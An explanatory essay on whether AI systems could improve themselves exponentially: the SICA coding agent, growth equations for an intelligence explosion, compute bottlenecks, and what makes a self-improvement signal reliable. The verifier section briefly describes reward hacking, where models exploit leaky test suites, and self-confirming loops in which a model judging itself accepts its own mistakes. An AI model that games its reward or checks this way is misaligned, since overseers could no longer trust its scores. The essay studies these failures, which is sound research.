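# Whether AI systems could improve themselves exponentially, and what a reliable self-improvement signal requires

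## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself, and what is a self-improvement signal?

An AI system improves itself when it takes part in changing itself, keeps the changes that help, and continues working in its changed form. If the changed system then helps to make the next change, the process is called recursive self-improvement. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) recounts that Alan Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1959 the mechanism he later named the "intelligence explosion". Researchers now have small working examples based on language models, the programs behind chatbots. AI companies also give their own models a growing share of the work of building new ones. The end point would be a system that designs and trains its successor without human help. Anthropic's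 *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of the company's own progress, reports that current systems have not reached that point.

People who expect a great deal from recursive self-improvement expect it to compound, like interest. Whether it can depends on computing power and on how hard the remaining problems are. It also depends on whether the system, or the people running it, can tell if a change made the system better or worse, though this is easier to overlook. The self-improvement signal is whatever they use to judge this.

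### One cycle, step by step

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent small enough to understand in full. SICA combines a language model with Python code that sends the model instructions and gives it tools to open files, change them and run commands. SICA's job is to edit code, and because the agent itself consists partly of code, the researchers could have it edit that code too.

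A round goes like this. The current version of the agent works through a set of problems, most of them in programming, and a scoring program records how well, how fast and how cheaply it did. The score goes into an archive next to the version that earned it. The best-scoring version so far then receives the instruction to look through the archive, find something worth improving, and write the improvement into the agent's code. This can take about an hour. The result is a new version, which faces the same problems. If it beats the old best, it becomes the next editor; if it does worse, it stays in the archive as an example of what not to do. The score for each problem is a weighted sum:

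U = 0.5 × (benchmark score, from 0 to 1) + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Cost counts only up to $10 and time only up to 300 seconds. If the agent runs out of time on a problem, that problem earns half of U.

Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000 in model usage fees. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, the agent began at 17% and peaked at 53%. Its score fluctuated along the way, with 38% after round 4, 27% after round 8, 47% after round 9, 27% after round 13 and 53% after round 14. With only 50 problems, chance alone moves a score near the middle of the scale by about seven percentage points either way, so some of these swings are probably noise. Others have a visible cause. The jump to 47% came in the round when the agent wrote itself a tool for finding where a program defines a given name.

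*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, describes them all by the same three operations: generate a candidate change, get feedback on it, and decide what to keep. One pass through these operations is an improvement cycle, and the time it takes is the generation time.

### The signal, the target and the proxy

In SICA, the self-improvement signal is the number U, which alone determines which version does the next round of editing. Robeyns and colleagues wanted a better coding agent. That is the target, and U is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. Even in this small case, the proxy and the target differ slightly. Much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing, which helps a lot under a five-minute limit but, as Robeyns and colleagues point out, matters less in ordinary SWE-bench results.

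The procedure that does the judging is called a verifier. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person. Two systems from the history in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show how much self-improvement depends on the verifier. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, may rewrite any of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. This is about as strict as a signal can be, and the need for proofs is why the design has remained largely theoretical. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, modified its own rules of thumb for solving problems without such a safeguard. Its practical success depended heavily on the user, who supplied the signal by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive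 rules.

### What there is to change

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it on text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can write and answer questions. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

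A reward in this sense is a score for one answer, while a self-improvement signal is a score for a change to the system. The same score can be both, as in SEAL, one of the methods that Zhou and colleagues survey. In SEAL, a model writes its own training material, and training on it updates the model's weights. The updated model's performance on a task is then the reward for writing the material.

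Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training and before deploying it, a pattern that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls train-then-infer. A frozen model can still do better on a hard question by reasoning longer, or by producing twenty answers and picking the best. But an improvement cycle has to produce something that persists after the question is answered, which this extra computation typically doesn't.

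An AI system that improves itself may produce new weights or new training data. It may also change the surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, which holds the instructions, memory, tools and control logic. In SICA, only the scaffold changed. Another possible result is a better training method. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and the new model must make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they do not carry over to real training runs. The result may also be better hardware. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) counts chip design and manufacture as part of AI research and development wherever they improve AI.

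The choice matters because these parts differ in how long each round of changes takes and in how much they can improve a system. An agent can rewrite an instruction in minutes, while a large training run takes months and a generation of chips takes years. But the gains from changing the scaffold alone seem to level off. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that frozen weights plausibly set an ultimate ceiling, and that going past it requires changing the weights or the architecture and developing the evaluation alongside. SICA's results are consistent with this argument, since the agent's edits barely improved results on two sets of hard mathematics and science questions where the underlying model already did well alone. Some edits may have interrupted the model's own reasoning. Other systems, such as *SIA* (2026), therefore change both the scaffold and the weights.

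### Open loops, closed loops and where the information comes from

Control engineers have older terms for part of this. In a closed-loop system the outputs come back as inputs, while in an open-loop system the inputs do not depend on the outputs. In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2024) applied this distinction to AI using the example of a paperclip-making machine. An open-loop machine cannot get better at its work, however few paperclips it makes, but a closed-loop machine can if its design lets it respond usefully to the shortfall. Worley suggested that governments might restrict closed-loop AI, because an open-loop AI needs someone else to improve it, which gives a human the chance to intervene.

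Worley lists the difficulties. Two open-loop systems joined together can form a closed one. A model with frozen weights closes a loop if it keeps notes and reads them later. And an open-loop model is still part of a larger closed loop that includes its developers, who watch how it performs and train a better one. Much of present AI development works this way, which is why a self-improvement signal may inform the people running a system as well as the system itself.

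A commenter on Worley's post objected to the definition. A chatbot rereads its own words each time it adds another, so its outputs do return as inputs, but this doesn't show whether the words were any good. Returned outputs give a system a record of what it did, but to steer towards an objective it also needs an evaluation of those outputs against that objective. The objection is right, and Worley's own example supports it, since the closed-loop machine improves by detecting that it makes fewer paperclips than it could.

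The evaluation can rely on offline computation, which uses only data and rules already held, with no new observation of the world. SICA's benchmark runs are almost entirely offline in this sense, because the problems and their tests already existed and running the code only worked out what they implied. Timing the runs is a small exception, because it measures a physical machine. Zhou and colleagues use "offline" differently, to mean any improvement that happens before deployment. Retraining a model on last month's customer complaints would be offline in their sense, even though the complaints are new observations of the world.

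Real-world feedback is information about what happened after the system acted on people, machines or nature. It can be slow no matter how capable the system is. Anthropic gives the example of a drug whose effects appear over decades of use.

Simulation lies between the two. A simulator is a program that imitates part of the world, so that a system can act in it and observe simulated consequences. In robotics, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a learned simulator known as a world model can plan a robot's actions or generate experience for its training. Another comment under Worley's post sketches how this might work for a fleet of robots. The robots would rehearse each task thousands or perhaps millions of times in the simulator, while its predictions would be checked against their sensor readings a moment later. The rehearsal is offline computation and can teach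 only what the simulator already contains, but the sensor readings are real-world feedback, from which the simulator can learn something new.

### Better at tasks, or better at improving

A system can get better at its work without getting better at improving itself. In ADAS, a forerunner of SICA, one agent did the tasks and a second, fixed agent rewrote the first. The task agent improved, but the second agent got no better at rewriting it. Robeyns and colleagues do not call this self-improvement. In SICA, they merged the two roles, hoping that a better coder would also make better edits to itself.

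That hope has to be tested, and it can fail. The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is a program that improves other programs and then receives its own code to improve. *Dalek* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the underlying model but fell with weaker models.

SICA's rise from 17% to 53% does not settle the matter either, because the original version might have done equally well if it had made all fifteen edits itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes controls to address this doubt. One keeps the initial improver while the rest of the system advances. If the full system, which also revises its improver, still does better, those revisions contributed something. Another control keeps the improver but withholds the knowledge it acquired from earlier repairs, to test whether that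 knowledge helps with later ones.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes between self-amplifying capacities and capacities that people care about for their own sake, such as the ability to do science. A capacity G is self-amplifying if increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. Programming ability is a candidate. If G explodes, a capacity H that people care about rises with it only to the extent that the two are correlated. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

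### Good's argument and its four premises

The classic argument that self-improvement could compound comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", and expected such a machine by the year 2000.

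The argument is valid, but it leaves out how much better each machine would be, how long each would take to build, and how a designer would find out that a new design was better. It also starts with a machine that already exceeds people at everything, whereas today's cycles start with systems well short of that. Chalmers allows that recursion could in principle start from a lower level, given a system with the right capacity to improve itself. For these weaker systems, the claim that improvement compounds needs four premises, all of which must hold for as long as the compounding continues.

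| Premise | What would break it | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A signal picks out real gains | The score rises and the target does not | What must a self-improvement signal do to be reliable, and how does feedback go wrong? |
| There are resources to keep trying changes | Chips, money or experiments run short | When would repeated self-improvement run out? |
| Gains feed into the next cycle | The system improves at tasks that do not help to improve it | Are AI systems compounding their own improvement today? |
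| Difficulty does not rise faster than ability | Each further gain demands more than the last one supplied | When would growth be exponential, or faster? |

In his passage, Good argues only for the third, while philosophers and forecasters have mostly debated the fourth. In *New report* (2013), which announced a paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the growth assumptions lack support, because good ideas in most fields become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

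Chalmers, who finds the argument broadly convincing, says it assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and gives an example of how it could fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Each generation still improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If the gain stayed at 10% per generation, intelligence would double roughly every seven generations.

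## When would repeated self-improvement grow exponentially, faster than that, or run out?

In Chalmers's example, the outcome turned on whether each gain was as large, in proportion, as the one before. Economists and AI forecasters usually write the same question as an equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the system's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent r determines how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth, so that doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r − 1). When r = 1, this rate stays at k, so growth is exponential. As the system improves, the rate falls if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1.

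If A starts at 1, the solution at r = 1 is e^(kt). For any other r it is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

Setting k to 0.693 a year makes ability double every year at r = 1. The other cases then look like this:

| Ability after | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.8 years | 2.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | about 1,100 |
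| 10 years | 7.9 | 20 | about 1,000 | no value |

The last column has no value at ten years because its curve becomes vertical after about 2.9 years. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.5, successive doublings take 1.2, 1.7 and 2.4 years. At r = 1.5, they take 0.85, 0.60 and 0.42 years, and infinitely many doublings take only 2.9 years in total. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, which occurs at time 1/((r − 1)k) for any r above 1.

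No value of r makes growth stop. At r = 0.5 ability still rises after a century, though by a smaller percentage each year. The equation needs another term to describe self-improvement that runs out, as it does when Chalmers's gains keep halving. The simplest choice gives dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, in which ability grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling K.

### Building r from the economics of research

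The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers never changes, r is 1 − β. This is always below 1, so progress slows unless the workforce keeps growing.

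AI can make the workforce grow. Suppose that AI does research as well as people do, and let A stand for its efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power. The AI workforce is then L = CA, where C is the computing power available to run it. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Take λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.41. Harder ideas cut the growth rate by a factor of 1.32. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7% with each doubling, and r is 1.1. Extra chips, by contrast, raise k and leave r alone. They bring a singularity closer if one is coming, but they cannot create one.

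Many authors use the letter r for a different number, λ/β, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Both numbers cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. In the example, λ/β is 1.25, and putting that into the growth equation would give the wrong curve. The ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it from historical data. When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

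*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of this returns ratio. The central values are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Most of the intervals contain 1, so past data don't establish whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

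A feedback loop can also be far too weak to matter. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post from the GPT-4 period, describes a factory that spends $10 million a year on making widgets. It pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. That saves $300,000 a year, so the factory needs more than 16 years to recover the cost and cannot fund an accelerating series of such projects.

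### Why the length of a cycle matters

The growth equation assumes that improvement is continuous, so a system benefits from a discovery as soon as it makes one. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, drops this assumption and finds that a vertical asymptote is much harder to reach than the equation suggests.

If the speed of improvement follows a power of ability, A, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but other formulas behave differently. The time a system needs for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by its current speed. A singularity occurs only if the times for all gains up to infinity add up to a finite total. With dA/dt = A log A, the total is infinite, yet growth outruns every exponential. Starting from 2, ability reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, and it remains finite at every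 later time. Ord suggests that such a formula could arise if A researchers work at once and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. This case is narrow, and Ord would call it a footnote if cycles took no time.

Suppose that ability rises only when an improvement cycle ends, and that every cycle takes at least some minimum time. Then only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is finite however fast the gains grow. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that cycle times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period, and that the gains add up without limit. For example, cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all fit into two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but too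 slowly to fit into any finite period, so they cannot produce a singularity however large the gains are.

On the r = 1.5 curve, the twentieth doubling would have to take about ten hours and the thirtieth about 19 minutes. A company with a three-month cycle might fit several doublings into one cycle, and its progress could grow faster than any exponential, but its curve would never become vertical.

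Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Used alone, the quickest cycles, which change only the scaffold, would probably stop producing gains, and the slower cycles of training models and developing chips each seem likely to have a minimum length. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, then become faster than exponential as AI takes over the work and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth would settle into a new and much steeper exponential, then flatten as ability nears some ceiling. Chips, algorithms or training data might set that ceiling, which could be far above today's level or quite close to it.

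*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a compatible result from an equation with a built-in delay. It defines a number R, by analogy with the reproduction number of an epidemic, as the extra research productivity that a gain feeds back, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, but its growth rate cannot exceed ln(R) divided by the length of the cycle. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small lead over the old trend takes at least about ten months to double, no matter how many chips or researchers a company adds. Near the limits of a research approach, progress gets harder until R drops below 1 and the amplification ends, though a new approach may start it again.

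R can also exceed 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose there are two equal companies, and each gain at one leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same company and 0.5 times as large at the other. Either company's gains would fade if it were alone, but R for the two together is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

These results make a singularity less likely, but self-improvement could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI merely made research run ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's progress. The results also make forecasting harder. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the approach to a singularity, but growth that kept rising by ten percentage points a month would never reach one, so a few measurements of accelerating growth cannot show what happens later.

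### What A measures

Whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a chess program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. The two differ because Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds.

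Ord shows that singularities are less sensitive to the choice of scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a system stops making mistakes at a certain kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. A claim that AI improves exponentially therefore means little unless it specifies the unit of measurement.

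The models use efficiency partly because it has a fairly natural unit, the computing power needed to do a given job. But in those models, growth in A means more AI workers of the same quality on the same chips. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

The bound holds only if AI workers can already do everything that research requires. Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore tracks efficiency separately from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both must improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the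 tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

Tadepalli measures capability with the time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, which gives capability a returns ratio of 3.45. The ratio for efficiency is 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the range of published evidence, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of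 draws, which is a more robust finding.

The high capability figure assumes that a research task's length determines whether AI can do it. This is doubtful because, as Ord notes, even a system with an infinite time horizon might lack creativity or sample efficiency, which the benchmark tasks do not test.

### When chips run short

The formula r = 1 + λ − β also rests on the assumption that research requires only thinking. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports one estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research computing power on experiments and other development work, and 10% on final training runs. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the number of AI systems doing research, while the supply of chips for their experiments would hardly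 grow.

The outcome depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If researchers can always manage with fewer runs, r is unchanged. In a middle case, called Cobb–Douglas, extra labour always helps but counts only in proportion to its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, r falls to 1 + λ/3 − β, and the most favourable central estimate of the returns ratio, 1.89 for language models, falls to 0.63. If every idea needs a set amount of experimental compute, the supply of chips caps research effort. Automation would then speed up research only once, after which r would return to 1 − β and progress would slow.

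The data do not yet show which case holds. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the same kind of model to figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The results conflicted. Tadepalli summarises them as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution.

Better algorithms could loosen the limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs, provided that lessons from small experiments carry over to large models. There is some evidence that they don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, new algorithms help only as training runs get bigger, and ability stops improving when the supply of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues also offer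 a more hopeful explanation, that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and that a company with a fixed stock of chips would search for different ones.

The other way to get past this limit is to buy more chips, which also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the wait for the next. Under that assumption, a cluster expected around 2030 on current trends would arrive around 2035. Companies could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of their chips, but this would leave fewer for experiments.

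Over a longer period, AI could help pay for and design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between several areas of research, together with the money that higher output makes available. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and only 5% of other research automated, a singularity occurs within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads fast enough. By Ord's theorem, a literal singularity would also require every cycle that feeds it, including chip manufacturing, to become infinitely short, so the result is better read as a sign of strong acceleration than as a predicted date.

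### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also contains the most direct attempt to compare today's feedback with the threshold. In METR (2026), a short note about the paper, two of its nine authors, who work at METR, explain that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous progress. The paper therefore focuses on self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without extra people or chips from outside.

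In the paper's model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Three numbers describe one trip around this loop, and acceleration sustains itself if their product exceeds 1:

(efficiency gained per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of ability) × (ability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

The efficiency gained from research is again the returns ratio, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rises about seven points when efficiency triples. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn triple research effort, or raise it about 15% per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus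 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the gain per point further below the threshold.

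The conclusion is fragile, though. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every source of improvement is counted. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would clear. According to the paper, the contribution of each point will probably rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The METR note describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. Whether AI companies are already speeding up is a separate question that requires direct measurements.

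### Friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already helps to build AI and predicts a year or more of rapid progress. But Lambert thinks the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because losses from friction grow as companies add more agents and chips.

Much of the argument is about how far working in parallel can speed up research. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four AI agents at once. Some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Lambert cites Amdahl's law from computer engineering, under which the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and left the other 10% unchanged, research would go only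 ten times faster. Lambert expects the remaining part to consist of the intuition of the best researchers, the time experiments take, and decisions about who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the apples on the lower branches. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early on, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each further 1%. The agents' result came from a single run on one problem, so it is weak evidence of how later models would do.

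Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, accounts for the same friction and still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. Standard growth models ignore this and let progress become arbitrarily fast if the workforce is large enough. Trammell argues that better simulators and better ways to coordinate agents raise the limit on useful parallel work. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces technology in general, an explosion comes later. If it only keeps pace with technology in general, growth is exponential, perhaps at a higher rate than before. Nobody has measured which of these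 holds. AI agents have some advantages over people in parallel work, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their work instantly, and developers could train them to think less alike.

A similar reply applies to the fixed 10% in Amdahl's law. On Tadepalli's figures, the part of research that needs people shrinks quickly, and it was the only obstacle to an explosion in just 7% of draws. Lambert could answer that this again relies on task length, which may miss the intuition that matters most. But Lambert doesn't say on what scale progress is "linear", and steady gains in benchmark points can accompany exponential gains in efficiency.

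Lambert's remaining objection is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, while the best researchers balance many aims at once. A model with a lower error is not always more useful to the people who work with it. None of the growth equations can express this objection, because in them A is ability itself and every cycle adds to it. A real cycle adds whatever changes its self-improvement signal accepts. If the signal accepts the wrong changes, the score can follow any of these curves while ability stays the same.

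## What must a self-improvement signal do to be reliable?

A system's ability rises only if the changes its signal accepts do more good than harm. A reliable signal tracks the target and does not share the errors of the system being judged. It can distinguish better from worse above the system's current level, and it detects both small gains despite noise and losses in other abilities. It is also fast enough, and uses few enough resources, to run in every cycle. How accurate it must be depends largely on how many of the proposed changes are improvements.

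### Accepting and rejecting changes

Suppose every proposed change either raises a system's ability by 3% or lowers it by 3%, and 30% of proposals help. A verifier accepts 90% of the helpful changes and 10% of the harmful ones. Out of 100 proposals, the system adopts 27 helpful changes and 7 harmful ones. Its ability grows by an average of about 0.6% per proposal, or about 1.8-fold in total. If only 10% of proposals help, the same verifier accepts 9 helpful changes and 9 harmful ones, and ability does not grow.

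The table shows ability after 100 proposals, starting from 1, for two verifiers that both accept 90% of helpful changes.

| Share of proposals that help | Verifier accepts 10% of harmful changes | Verifier accepts 1% of harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

If p is the share of proposals that help, growth requires

p × (share of helpful changes accepted) > (1 − p) × (share of harmful changes accepted)

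Helpful changes tend to become rarer as a system uses up the easy ones. If the verifier doesn't improve, compounding can therefore stop while useful changes still exist. Keeping it going requires a better verifier or better proposals.

Real proposals can be this poor. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and the task.

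Much of the progress in a self-improving system can come from selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of scored versions. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyzed its logs and found that a typical change fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In a run where each working version replaced its parent regardless of score, the success rate started at 20% and never exceeded 23.3% in 80 rounds. With selection by score, it reached 50%. Simulated changes with an average effect of zero gave almost the same results, with medians of 24% without selection and 51% with it. Selection alone could therefore have produced the rise, although the simulation does not rule out other causes.

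The worked example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real gains and losses differ in size. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates, or rules for deciding whether to keep a change. The usual gate keeps any change that scores higher on a set of validation tasks. On average, 45.59% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for a gate that required statistical evidence. Yet agents gained about 23.6 percentage points with the usual gate and 24.8 with the statistical one, probably because the useful changes were large enough to outweigh many small mistakes.

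Reinforcement learning can also work with a much less accurate verifier, because each verdict changes the weights only slightly. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this method using a number J, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Accuracy rises if J is positive and falls if it is negative. The verifier in the example has a J of 0.8, so training with it would still improve a model that got only 10% of its answers right.

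Experiments support this tolerance. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that the theory assumes errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Such random errors average out over many answers, but if a verifier makes the same mistake every time, training reinforces it.

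### Tracking the target

A rise in the score has to mean progress towards the target, and a low average error rate does not guarantee this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines models that learned to program from test suites weak enough to pass some wrong programs. The suites still separated right programs from wrong ones on average, and training did not make wrong programs more common. But close to half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, and these cases clustered on particular tasks. Such gaps matter more once a system learns to exploit them, which is called reward hacking.

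The test also has to judge what people will keep, whether that is a trained model or the procedure that produced it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two. Suppose a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, yields a model with a better score. That is a reason to keep the model, but finding out whether the lower rate is better for future training runs takes repeated runs with both settings.

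### Errors in common

A judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it judges. If a model answers 10% of questions wrongly, a judge that catches nine in ten of those errors, whatever their cause, leaves undetected errors in 1% of all answers. But a judge that shares the model's misconceptions may accept every wrong answer, making the model appear perfect. This risk is greatest when a model judges its own work.

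*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this a self-confirming loop. It cites research in which rewards based on a model's confidence strengthened the mistakes the model was surest about. It also describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. With no outside check, the amount they changed each round fell by 55%, and they mostly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round restarted progress.

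### Saturation

A fixed test becomes less informative as a system approaches a perfect score, a problem called saturation. If the current version solves 98 of 100 tasks, the next can gain at most two points, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Once a version solves every task, the test cannot guide further improvement.

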